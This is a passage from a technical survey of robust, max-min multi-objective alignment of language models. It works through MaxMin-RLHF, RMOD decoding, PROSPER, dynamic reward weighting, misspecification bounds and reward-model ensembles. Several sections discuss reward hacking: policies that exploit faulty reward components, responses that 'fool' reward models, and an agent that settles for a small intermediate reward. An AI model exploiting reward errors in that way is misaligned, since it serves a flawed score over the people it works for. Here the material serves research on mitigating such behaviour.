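The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, with GPT-4 simulating 60 users from two groups. The grouping procedure placed every user in the correct group after four iterations. The single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70 per cent with equal groups to 42 per cent, worse than guessing, when the data favoured the majority ten to one. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's responses with those of the original Tulu model. The table gives the win rates for three pairs of groups, with the majority first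 where the groups are unequal.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

With ten-to-one data, training on a single reward left the minority worse off than no training in all three pairs. But the max-min models appear to have learned their rewards from equal groups, so the second row is the better comparison, and there the second group gains 2 to 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training on a single reward harms the minority than that max-min training helps.

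Max-min training ignores group size, so a group of one counts as much as a group of a million if the clustering identifies it. The choice of how many clusters to use therefore affects whose preferences the training protects.

### A game at each step of writing

Retraining a language model for every new set of reward models takes a lot of compute. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) leave the model unchanged and play the game while it generates text. Their method, RMOD, builds a response from blocks of a few tokens (words or parts of words). At each step, the policy chooses a probability for every possible next block $z$, and the weight player chooses weights on the reward components.

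The payoff needs an estimate of how a block will affect the finished response. Let $V_k(z)$ be the expected final score from reward model $k$ if the response continues with $z$ and the reference policy then writes the rest. The game is

$$\max_\pi \min_w \; \lambda \sum_k w_k V_k(\pi) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad V_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}V_k(z).$$

A larger $\lambda$ allows the policy to move further from the reference policy, so $\lambda$ has the same role as $1/\beta$. The payoff is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so an equilibrium exists and the game has the same value whichever player moves first.

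To solve the game, fix the weights and define

$$\pi_w(z) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{\lambda\, w\cdot V(z)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, e^{\lambda\, w\cdot V(z)}.$$

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the payoff into

$$\log Z(w) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w).$$

The divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi_w$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi_w$ is the unique best reply and its payoff is $\log Z(w)$. This policy raises the reference probabilities of blocks with a high weighted value. The weight player therefore only has to minimise $\log Z(w)$, a convex problem with one variable per component, regardless of the number of possible blocks.

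The derivative of $\log Z(w)$ with respect to $w_k$ is $\lambda V_k(\pi_w)$. At the minimum, every component with positive weight has the same expected value, and any component with zero weight has a value at least as high. As with an entropy bonus, the best reply is unique, so the equilibrium weights determine the equilibrium policy.

In the three-policy example, treat A, B and C as three possible blocks, with a reference that picks each a third of the time. With $w_1$ on the first component, the weight player minimises

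$$e^{\lambda w_1} + e^{0.8\lambda(1-w_1)} + e^{0.4\lambda}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w_1 = \tfrac49 - 0.124/\lambda$, or zero if that is negative. For $\lambda=5$ the weights are (0.42, 0.58).

| $\lambda$ | Weights | Probabilities of A, B and C | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | – | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0.467, 0.400) |
| 0.2 | (0, 1) | 0.31, 0.36, 0.33 | (0.440, 0.421) |
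| 1 | (0.32, 0.68) | 0.30, 0.38, 0.32 | (0.430, 0.430) |
| 5 | (0.42, 0.58) | 0.32, 0.40, 0.29 | (0.432, 0.432) |
| 50 | (0.44, 0.56) | 0.42, 0.53, 0.05 | (0.442, 0.442) |

At $\lambda=5$ the policy still uses C 29 per cent of the time, because avoiding C would move it further from the reference. But it achieves 0.432 of the 0.444 available without a penalty.

The table also contradicts Son and colleagues' general claim that a low $\lambda$ spreads the weights evenly and a high one concentrates them on a single component. Here a low $\lambda$ concentrates them. When $\lambda$ is small, $\log Z(w)$ is close to $\lambda$ times the weighted value of the reference policy, and the weight player minimises that by putting all the weight on the reference's worst component. A low $\lambda$ did give nearly equal weights in the paper's experiments, but probably because the algorithm starts from equal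 weights and takes a limited number of steps that get smaller as $\lambda$ does, so it may stop before the weights have moved far.

### What the practical version changes

No computer can score every possible block of 16 tokens, so RMOD approximates. For each reward model, Son and colleagues first train a value function, a network that predicts a response's final score from an unfinished draft. Then, for each block, the algorithm

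1. draws $K$ candidate blocks from the reference model,
2. scores each candidate with every value function,
3. starts from equal weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the estimate of $Z(w)$,
4. appends the candidate with the highest weighted value to the response.

The weight update in step 3 is close to the multiplicative-weights rule of Syed and Schapire. According to an appendix, the two differ only by an additional factor of the current weight in the exponent. The printed formula for estimating $Z(w)$ multiplies each sampled candidate by its probability under the reference model, but sampling from that model already makes likely blocks appear more often. A plain average over the candidates would estimate $Z(w)$ correctly.

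Step 4 has a larger effect, because it replaces a random choice with the best candidate. At the weights (0.42, 0.58), A scores 0.42, B scores 0.46 and C scores 0.40, so B wins whenever it is among the candidates. The sampled candidates differ from step to step, which moves the weights a little and restores some mixing. With 16 candidates and exact weights for each sample, the rule picks A about a third of the time and B the rest. Its worst component is about 0.35, lower than the reference policy's 0.40. With more candidates, the samples become more alike, the rule nearly always picks B, and the worst component falls towards zero.

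The loss is probably smaller in practice, because real blocks are more varied than three fixed options and the weights change as the response grows. Drawing a candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda w\cdot V(z)}$ would avoid the loss by approximating the equilibrium policy, and it would take almost no extra computation.

Son and colleagues tested RMOD with Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, on three datasets. One has two reward components, helpfulness and harmlessness. UltraFeedback has five, including safety and truthfulness, and ValuePrism has up to ten values, such as autonomy and compassion. A response counts as a worst-case win if its lowest score is higher than the lowest score of the reference model's response to the same prompt. When reward models scored the responses, RMOD beat the alternatives by up to 20 per cent on the two-component dataset. The differences were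 smaller on the same 1,024 prompts when the judge was GPT-4o, which was not used in the decoding.

| Method | Worst-case wins (GPT-4o) | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% | 3.28 |
| Best of 16 full responses, by helpfulness only | 58.5% | 1.00 |
| Model trained to imitate RMOD's responses | 57.9% | 0.32 |
| Blockwise decoding with equal weights | 57.6% | 3.14 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO), equal weights | 54.6% | 0.32 |
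| Direct training on preference pairs (DPO), equal weights | 52.8% | 0.32 |
| Best of 16 full responses, by lowest reward | 52.6% | 1.00 |

Comparing RMOD with equal-weight blockwise decoding isolates the adversary's effect. The difference is 1.5 points, about the standard error of a single win rate on this many prompts. Choosing among 16 full responses by helpfulness alone did about as well as RMOD, while choosing by each response's lowest reward did much worse. Son and colleagues attribute the worse result to over-optimisation of the harmlessness reward model, which changing the weights cannot fix.

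Solving for the adversary's weights adds less than 4.5 per cent to the time for blockwise decoding. The method is ten times slower than ordinary generation because it scores 16 candidates for every block. Training the model on RMOD's responses to 16,000 prompts removes that slowdown and keeps most of the measured gain.

On ValuePrism, RMOD continued to outperform equal-weight decoding as the number of components rose to ten, although both methods' worst scores fell. A side experiment on UltraFeedback without the safety component is harder to interpret. The remaining objectives were positively correlated, and RMOD scored higher than equal-weight decoding on all of them. Equal-weight decoding picks the block with the highest average predicted value, so it should at least have the higher average score. Errors in the value functions, or effects that build up over many blocks, must account for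 part of RMOD's advantage there.

*MATO* (2026) also has an adversary adjust the weights during decoding, but keeps them near weights that the user supplies. It tracks a running estimate of how well the text so far serves each preference and shifts weight towards the neglected ones. A parameter $\tau$ controls how far the weights may move. If a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ holds the weights near the user's, the adversary's best choice is to multiply each of the user's weights by $e^{-R_k/\tau}$, where $R_k$ is the running reward for preference $k$, and rescale. This suits a user who has a rough idea of the right weights, for whom letting the adversary choose from the full weight set would be too cautious.

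### Criteria on which preferences run in circles

The judgements a reward model learns from can form a cycle, but the model's own preferences cannot, because it assigns each response a number. Suppose one criterion ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three criteria then favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so no response beats both of the others. Zhang and colleagues found such cycles when a language model acted as the judge on 100 prompts. Asking the model about each criterion separately made the cycles rarer but did not eliminate them.

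Their Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner works with comparisons directly. The adversary picks the criterion and also a rival policy $\pi'$, which pays a penalty for straying from the reference:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{w(\cdot)} \; \min_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,w(x)\cdot P(\pi\succ\pi'\mid x) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\big].$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi'\mid x)$ lists, for each criterion, the probability that the policy's response beats the rival's, and $w(x)$ may vary by prompt. The order of play matters in games with both a rival and several criteria, so the definition has the learner commit first.

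Training three players against one another would be slow and unstable, but two of them have simple best replies. For a fixed policy and fixed weights, the rival's best reply is the reference policy with more probability on responses that tend to beat the learner. Substituting it leaves the payoff

$$-\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, e^{-w\cdot P_\pi(y')/\beta},$$

where $P_\pi(y')$ lists the learner's chances of beating response $y'$. This payoff is concave in the weights, and a concave function over a set of weight vectors reaches its minimum at a corner. The weight player therefore puts everything on one criterion, which the algorithm finds by trying each in turn. Only the learner remains to be trained.

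By setting $\beta$, a designer chooses how strong a rival the policy must withstand, as the earlier driving example shows. In that example, driving style A always wins on comfort, style B always wins on speed, and a learner that commits first can guarantee only ¼. Suppose the reference policy plays A and B half the time each. The even mixture is still the learner's best choice, but its value, including the rival's penalty, is 0.32 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.47 at $\beta=1$. As $\beta$ grows, the rival approaches the reference policy and the value approaches ½.

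In each iteration, the training algorithm, PROSPER, samples responses from the current policy and from the reference, and has the judge compare them on every criterion. For each prompt, it finds the criterion on which the policy does worst. It then scores each response by its chance of beating the reference's responses on that criterion, giving the most weight to the reference responses that the current policy tends to lose to. Finally, a regression adjusts the policy so that differences in log-probability between responses follow differences in their scores.

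Zhang and colleagues prove that one of the policies produced during training comes close to the best achievable value if the regression is accurate and the reference policy gives enough probability to the responses an optimal policy would use. The designer can find that policy by estimating the value of each saved policy and keeping the best. This doesn't require knowing the true weights, as choosing a policy from Syed and Schapire's mixture does, because each policy's value already accounts for the worst-case weights.

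The experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters on prompts that each came with a checklist of criteria. The judge, Qwen3-14B, compared responses item by item. The main competitor, RLCF, combines scores for the checklist items using weights that a language model writes. The table also includes two simplified versions of PROSPER. One uses a single verdict from the judge on the whole checklist, and the other always uses the reference as the rival.

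| Training | 7B Arena-Hard | 7B AlpacaEval | 3B Arena-Hard | 3B AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 12.8 |
| RLCF | 42.6 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 11.6 |
| PROSPER, single verdict | 44.2 | 38.2 | 22.9 | 7.4 |
| PROSPER, reference as rival | 47.6 | 33.6 | 25.1 | 20.0 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 37.6 | 26.0 | 20.9 |

Both benchmarks measure general response quality with another language model as judge, and the AlpacaEval scores correct for length. PROSPER does best in three of the four columns. Splitting the checklist makes the larger difference in most columns, while the adaptive rival adds 1 to 4 points. On a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, the average fell by about a point at both model sizes, so training against the worst criterion did little damage to other abilities.

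The experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from choosing the worst criterion. Measuring that would require a comparison with a version that uses the same judge and the same separate criteria but weights them equally. The benchmarks also measure overall quality, so they do not test whether the policy still performs well when the weights change.

### One set of weights, or one for every prompt

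MaxMin-RLHF chooses one worst-off group for all prompts together. PROSPER chooses a worst criterion for each prompt, and RMOD recomputes the weights for every block. A weight player that can adapt to the prompt has more options, so it can only lower the payoff. For any policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\min_k r_k(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min_k \mathbb{E}_y\, r_k(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \min_k \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, r_k(x,y),$$

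because the average of several minima cannot exceed the minimum of the averages. The right-hand side has one set of weights for all prompts, the middle has one for each prompt, and the left has one for each finished response.

Letting the weights vary by prompt can change which policy is best. Suppose half of all prompts ask for a tax calculation and half for a letter of condolence, and answers are scored on accuracy and warmth. The model can answer the tax question accurately but coldly, scoring (1, 0), or give a mediocre answer scoring (0.3, 0.3). For the letter, it can choose between (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3). If the same weights apply to every prompt, the best policy specialises and averages (0.5, 0.5). If the weights can vary by prompt, the weight player can put all the weight on warmth for the tax calculation and on accuracy for the letter. The learner then gives the mediocre answer to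 both and averages (0.3, 0.3), which is worse on both components than specialising.

If the true weights are the same for every prompt, the cautious policy gives up 0.2 for nothing. Choosing weights separately for each prompt makes sense when success on one prompt cannot make up for failure on another. For example, harmful advice to one user is no less harmful because the model was careful with another. PROSPER also reduces the problem by giving each prompt its own checklist, since a sensible checklist for a tax question would not include warmth. The guarantee then depends on whoever writes the checklists, and it does not cover any criterion they leave out for a prompt.

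Taking the minimum for each finished response is stricter still. In the three-policy example, a coin flip between A and B now scores zero, as it does under GGF-DQN's minimum within each episode, so randomising no longer helps and C becomes the best choice. *MINT* (2026) applies the per-response minimum to training data. It selects preference pairs by their lowest objective, so it needs no weights, and it reports more balanced improvement across objectives. RMOD's worst-case win rate also takes the minimum for each response, so it is a stricter test than the game RMOD solves.

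### Changing the weights without an adversary

Weights can change during training for reasons unrelated to robustness. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, want to spend training effort where it achieves most. Their gradient-based method updates the weights by

$$w_k \;\propto\; w_k \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\,\Big\langle \nabla J_k,\; \sum_j \nabla J_j\Big\rangle\Big),$$

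where $\nabla J_k$ is the direction in which the model's parameters should move to raise component $k$, and $\eta$ and $\mu$ set the step size. A component gains weight if it still has a lot to learn or if learning it also improves the others.

This rule and the adversary can move weight in opposite directions. In the three-policy example, suppose the starting policy plays A, B and C equally often, with a softmax turning its parameters into probabilities. Its value vector is (0.467, 0.400), so the adversary moves weight to the second component. The inner products in the formula are 0.012 for the first component and −0.009 for the second, so the gradient rule moves weight to the first, even though its value is already higher. If a broken sensor produces a component that no policy can change, that component has a zero gradient, so the rule moves weight away from it, whereas the adversary may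 put all the weight there.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With GRPO, the gradient rule matched the best fixed weighting's accuracy of 83.6 per cent and shortened the average response from 831 tokens to 650. The model quickly learned to be brief, so the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

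A second method keeps the user's weights fixed and multiplies the whole reward by a larger factor after any step that produces a new best trade-off on a validation set. This method sped up training only marginally, whereas the gradient rule needed about six fewer steps on average, out of roughly 70, to reach its best trade-offs.

Both methods gained little on two other models, for which shorter responses meant lower accuracy. The choice of weights matters most when objectives conflict in this way, and neither method offers a guarantee in that case. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, address conflicts more directly by adjusting the training step when the objectives' gradients conflict. They prove that their method converges to a point where no small change improves every objective at once, while respecting the user's weights. If those weights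 are wrong, the method optimises the wrong trade-off.

When users can state their weights at the time of use, a worst-case policy is unnecessarily cautious. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains one model that receives the weights as an input. The standard approach maximises the average return over randomly drawn weights, whereas the paper has an adversary choose the distribution of weights. In the three-policy example, such a model can play A when the first weight is above 4/9 and B when it is below. It still earns 4/9 at the worst weights, as the minimax theorem requires. When only the first component matters, it earns 1, while the equilibrium mixture earns 4/9.

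*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) replaces the single adaptable model with a small portfolio of policies. In the three-policy example, a portfolio of A and B is enough because, whatever the weights, one of the two is optimal, but someone still has to supply the weights to choose between them.

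## What the equilibrium guarantees when the reward is misspecified

Suppose the true reward is $w^*\cdot r$, a weighted sum of the components, and $w^*$ belongs to the weight set $W$. Write $\bar\pi$ for the equilibrium policy and $v$ for the game value. Then

$$w^*\cdot V(\bar\pi) \;\ge\; \min_{w\in W} w\cdot V(\bar\pi) \;=\; v.$$

The inequality holds because a minimum over $W$ cannot exceed the payoff at any one member of $W$. The equality holds because the equilibrium policy is a max-min policy. The proof uses no information about $w^*$ except that it lies in $W$. If several people hold different weights, all in $W$, the same policy therefore earns at least $v$ under each person's weights.

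The equilibrium guarantees a minimum average reward of $v$, but the best policy for the true weights may earn far more. In the three-policy example, the mixture averages 4/9 whatever the true weights are, while the best policy for those weights can earn as much as 1. The proof also doesn't ensure that $v$ is large. If every policy drives badly under some allowed weighting, $v$ is low and the guarantee is of little use. Because the guarantee is an average over runs, a single run of the mixture can earn nothing if it draws A and only the second component matters.

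Suppose the true weights $w^*$ fall outside $W$, and turning an allowed weight vector into $w^*$ means moving a total weight of $d$ from some components to others. The policy's payoff then falls below $v$ by at most $d$ times the gap between its highest and lowest totals. In the earlier case, the designer put the first weight between 0.6 and 0.8 but it was really 0.1, so $d$ is 0.5. A's two totals are 1 apart, so the bound guarantees a payoff of at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is exactly what A earns. The 4/9 mixture has equal totals, so no error in the weights can lower its payoff. A designer who is unsure about the limits of the weight set can therefore check how far apart the trained policy's totals are.

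The proof requires the true reward to be one the adversary could have chosen, or close to one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* makes the same assumption for its guarantee, although its adversary chooses from a different set of rewards.

### When no weights reproduce the true reward

Usually no weighted sum of the components equals the true reward exactly. Syed and Schapire measure the mismatch by the representation error,

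$$\varepsilon_R = \min_{w}\max_s \big|R^*(s) - w\cdot r(s)\big|,$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward. Let $\hat w$ be the weight vector that attains this minimum. In any state, the true reward and $\hat w\cdot r$ differ by at most $\varepsilon_R$, so over a whole run the discounted totals differ by at most $\varepsilon_R(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$. Writing $V^*$ for the true return, this gives one bound for the learner and one for the expert:

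$$V^*(\bar\pi) \ge \hat w\cdot V(\bar\pi) - \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V^*(\pi_E) \le \hat w\cdot V(\pi_E) + \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}.$$

Subtracting the second from the first, and using the game's guarantee for $\hat w$, gives

$$V^*(\bar\pi) - V^*(\pi_E) \;\ge\; v - \frac{2\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is the representation-error term in Syed and Schapire's bound. The factor of 2 arises because the components may overestimate the learner's value and underestimate the expert's at the same time. Their corollary for the game without an expert keeps the 2, but only the first inequality matters there, so a single $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ is enough.

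With $\varepsilon_R = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the term $2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ is $0.1/0.01 = 10$. Components of at most 1 per step give discounted totals of at most 100, so an error of 0.05 per step can reduce the guarantee by a tenth of that maximum (or a twentieth without an expert). A longer horizon raises the loss and the maximum by the same factor, so the fraction stays the same. A loss of 10 leaves most of the guarantee if the game value $v$ is 40, but if $v$ is 8, the policy may be worse than the expert.

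The full loss occurs only if the policy spends all its time in states where the components overstate the true reward. Training can cause this because it steers the policy toward states where the components are high, and some of those are high by mistake. In the example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the faulty reward for an intermediate state is only a twentieth of the reward for the final goal, the same proportion as an $\varepsilon_R$ of 0.05 on a scale of 1. The agent still settles in the intermediate state instead of going for the goal, because it can collect the small reward at every step.

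A bound based on the largest error over all states can be much too pessimistic. A policy's actual loss is the error weighted by its occupancy measure. If the components are off by 1 in states that take up one per cent of the policy's discounted time, and correct elsewhere, the loss is 1 on the scale of 100, whereas the bound with $\varepsilon_R = 1$ allows a loss of 100. A designer could estimate the actual loss by asking people to score a sample of the states that the trained policy visits. A sample from old driving data would not work, because the policy may visit states that nobody drove through before.

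Adding components can reduce $\varepsilon_R$, but each one gives the weight player another option, so $v$ can only stay the same or fall. In the extreme case, adding a negated copy of every component reduces the relative game's value to zero. A longer list of components is therefore not necessarily safer, and it makes sense to add a component when it removes a specific, known error.

### The value is stable and the policy is not

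Errors can also enter through the payoffs, for instance when the simulator or the value estimates are slightly off. Suppose every policy's total on every component changes by at most $\delta$. Then any weighted average of the totals also changes by at most $\delta$, and so does each policy's lowest such average. The game value is the highest of these lows, so it moves by at most $\delta$, and the old equilibrium policy still secures at least $v - \delta$ in the new game. *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games* (Balachander, Guha and Raskin, 2020) proves the same for zero-sum games played on graphs, where the payoff is a long-run average.

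A small change in the rewards can completely change the equilibrium policy. If C's totals in the three-policy example rise from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.45, 0.45), C beats the mixture of A and B on both components and the learner plays only C, while the game value rises only from 0.444 to 0.45. The switch happens as soon as C's totals pass 4/9, so raising them from 0.444 to 0.445 is enough.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses this kind of jump for a single reward. The optimal value of each action is stable, moving by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in the reward. The policy is stable if each state has a unique best action, for the given reward and all rewards near it. If two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make a deterministic policy switch from one to the other. Xu proves this by starting from the desired advantage $\epsilon$ for one tied action and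 showing that changing the reward by at most $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ anywhere is enough to produce it. Choosing evenly among $m$ tied actions helps little, because the same tiny change still shifts a share $(m-1)/m$ of the probability.

Xu extends the analysis to several rewards but assumes that the weights stay fixed when the rewards change, and remarks that reward-dependent weights would need a fuller treatment. In the game, the weights depend on the rewards. When the equilibrium is a mixture, its policies have the same weighted total at the equilibrium weights, so ordinary training at those weights is unstable. But the mixture changes smoothly as long as it keeps the same members. If A's first total rises from 1 to 1.05, the learner lowers the probability of A from 0.444 to 0.432, whereas ordinary training at the old equilibrium weights would play A all the time.

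An entropy bonus smooths out the remaining jumps. Xu proves that it makes the policy change in proportion to the reward, though it also lowers the return somewhat. In the three-policy example, with a bonus of 0.1, C's probability rises from 24 to 35 per cent when its totals rise from 0.4 to 0.45. With a bonus of 0.01, it rises from less than 1 per cent to 47 per cent. The policy is still mathematically continuous in that case, but a small change in the reward can change it greatly.

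All of this relies on the game being zero-sum. Balachander and colleagues show how much damage payoff errors can do otherwise, using a game where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then plays its best reply. In their example, the leader's best strategy earns 10, because the follower slightly prefers the reply that suits the leader. Errors of up to 0.6 in the payoffs can reverse that preference, and the leader then earns 0. They propose planning against every reply within some margin of the follower's best. With a margin of 1.2, the leader chooses a different strategy, which earns 8 in the original game and loses at most 0.6 to the errors.

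A designer who fixes the weights before training is in the leader's position. The learner maximises the weighted sum, while the designer cares about something else, such as the worst component. In the example with C at (0.45, 0.45), suppose the designer chooses the weights (0.444, 0.556), which make C the best policy by a small margin. If the simulator overstates A's first total by 0.02, A becomes the best policy for these weights, and the worst component drops from 0.45 to 0. In the max-min game, the learner still plays C despite the same error.

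When the equilibrium switched from the mixture to C, the two listed components rose only from 0.444 to 0.45, but the switch can have a large effect on anything the components leave out.

### A component that nobody listed

Suppose the designer forgot a third component, on which A scores −2 and B and C each score 0.5. The equilibrium mixture of the original example scores $\tfrac49(-2)+\tfrac59(0.5)\approx-0.61$ on it, compared with 0.5 for C. The learner has no reason to prefer C, because its payoff does not depend on the third component.

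| Choice | Worst of the two listed components | Third component | Payoff with equal weights on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 | −0.33 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Equilibrium of the two-component game | 0.444 | −0.61 | 0.09 |
| Equilibrium of the three-component game | 0.404 | 0.404 | 0.404 |

If the missing component has weight $\omega$ in the true reward, the two-component equilibrium earns $\tfrac49(1-\omega) - 0.61\,\omega$, which stays positive until $\omega$ reaches about 0.42. So omitting a component with a small weight does limited damage here. But if that component's totals were much lower, as they would be for a serious injury, even a small weight would make the payoff negative.

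The last row shows the game with all three components. The learner plays C 91 per cent of the time, and the guarantee is only 0.04 lower than when the third component is omitted. The weight player puts less than 4 per cent of the weight on the third component at this equilibrium. A designer who saw such a small weight might drop the component as irrelevant, which would bring back the policy that scores −0.61.

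According to Xu, leaving a component out of the reward is sure to cause some loss if the trained policy reaches a state where some action matches the policy's usual behaviour on the training reward and beats it on the missing component. Such ties are common in language models. If the reward checks only the final answer, a response that ignores the requested format scores as well as one that follows it, and a small bonus for the right format breaks the tie. Breaking a tie in the game can do more harm. A and B tie at the equilibrium weights, and always choosing B would raise the third component from −0.61 to 0.5, but it would also reduce the first component to zero.

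### Does the theorem on omitted attributes cover max-min training?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the agent's reward ends at its lowest possible value. Their theorem assumes that the reward is strictly increasing, meaning that raising any one attribute it includes raises the reward. The minimum of several attributes does not have this property, because if safety is the lowest attribute, more speed does not raise the minimum. The proof relies on the assumption when it uses resources freed by lowering a missing attribute to raise a single included one. So it is not obvious that the theorem holds when the reward is a minimum.

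The result still holds, with a small change to the proof. Suppose the agent has converged to a state where some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. In their model the limit on resources is continuous and every attribute uses some, so lowering the unmentioned attribute a little leaves room to raise all the mentioned attributes by some small amount $\delta$. This raises the lowest of them, and every weighted sum of them, by $\delta$, so the argument works for any weight set. The agent could therefore have done better, which contradicts the assumption that it had converged. The same change repairs the half of their second theorem that matters here, which gives the conditions for an unbounded loss.

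Their recommender example has four attributes, whose squares may add up to at most 100, and true utility is the sum of the four. Suppose that no attribute can go below zero. An agent that maximises only advertising revenue reaches a utility of 10. An agent that maximises the lower of revenue and engagement quality raises both to about 7.1 and leaves diversity and community well-being at zero, for a utility of 14.1. The best possible state has all four attributes at 5, for a utility of 20. The max-min objective thus prevents the agent from neglecting engagement quality in favour of revenue, but does not protect the two attributes it leaves out.

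This applies to a real task only to the extent that resources are as exchangeable as the model assumes. In the three-policy example they are not, and the third component ends at −0.61 instead of its minimum of −2. Lowering it further would require more of policy A, which would reduce the second component. A component missing from the reward may even benefit by luck. For example, if A and B scored 0.5 on it and C scored −2, the equilibrium mixture would get the highest possible total.

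Worst-case reasoning about attributes the reward omits rules out every useful policy unless it assumes some limit on what can go wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a setting in which a person can give the robot a new reward at regular intervals or switch it off. The robot may gain a tiny amount $\epsilon$ on an attribute the reward mentions while an omitted one falls at rate $1/\epsilon$. Because this is possible, the max-min choice is to switch the robot off at once.

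One of the two such limits they propose is a robot that leaves all unmentioned attributes at their starting levels. If its reward is the true utility with those attributes held fixed, every gain in reward is a gain in utility. A max-min reward would lose this property. For example, moving two mentioned attributes from (10, 1) to (2, 2) raises the minimum from 1 to 2 but cuts the sum from 11 to 4, which is a loss if utility is their sum. Measuring each attribute from its starting level, as the game relative to an expert does, restores most of the property. If the smallest improvement is not negative, no mentioned attribute has fallen, so utility has not fallen. For a designer who can keep side effects small, this is another argument for using the current system as the expert.

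The other limit requires that the robot never waste resources, so an unmentioned attribute falls only when a mentioned one rises. The person then mentions the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, and revises the list as the state changes. Each small enough step increases true utility, as long as the person can still change the reward. In the game, this would mean updating the list of components during training and deployment. Neither limit is easy to enforce, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this for the first.

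### Reward models that share a mistake

A designer can also take the minimum over several reward models trained to measure the same quality, in the hope that when one overestimates a response, another does not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, call this worst-case optimisation. Each response gets the lowest score that any model in the ensemble assigns to it. If, for every response, at least one model does not overestimate it, the lowest score never exceeds the true quality, so a policy's average true quality is at least as high as its average score. This guarantee doesn't require the true reward to be a weighted sum of the models' rewards.

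The condition fails when the models share an error. Write the score of model $k$ as $r_k = q + c + u_k$, where $q$ is the true quality, $c$ is an error common to all the models, and $u_k$ is the model's own error. Since the weights sum to one,

$$w\cdot r = q + c + w\cdot u.$$

The weight player can look for the most pessimistic $u_k$, but it cannot change $c$. A made-up example with three models shows the difference.

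| Answer | True quality | Scores from three models | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Fools one model | 0.3 | 0.3, 0.2, 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Fools all three | 0.6 | 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The minimum correctly rejects the second answer, which the mean prefers to the first. Both rules choose the third.

Two studies from 2023 tested ensembles and came to different conclusions. Coste and colleagues used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained ensembles of five smaller models on its preferences, flipping a quarter of the labels in some experiments to imitate human disagreement. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, using the lowest of the five scores showed no sign of overoptimisation, the point at which the trained score keeps rising while true quality falls. Using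 the mean score did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Final quality was about 30 per cent higher with ensembles than with single models when the labels were clean, and about 75 per cent higher when they were noisy. With reinforcement learning (PPO), using the lowest score reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the policy's quality.

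In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model on human preference data. The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they disagreed about the outputs of a policy trained against one of them, and they disagreed more if they came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles that combined different pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles that shared one. When the largest models were used to pick the best of several summaries, those chosen by the mean score of an ensemble across pretraining runs beat the starting policy 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3 per cent for single models. Taking the minimum score was worse overall than the other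 ways of combining scores, though it was slightly better than the mean for smaller models on summaries.

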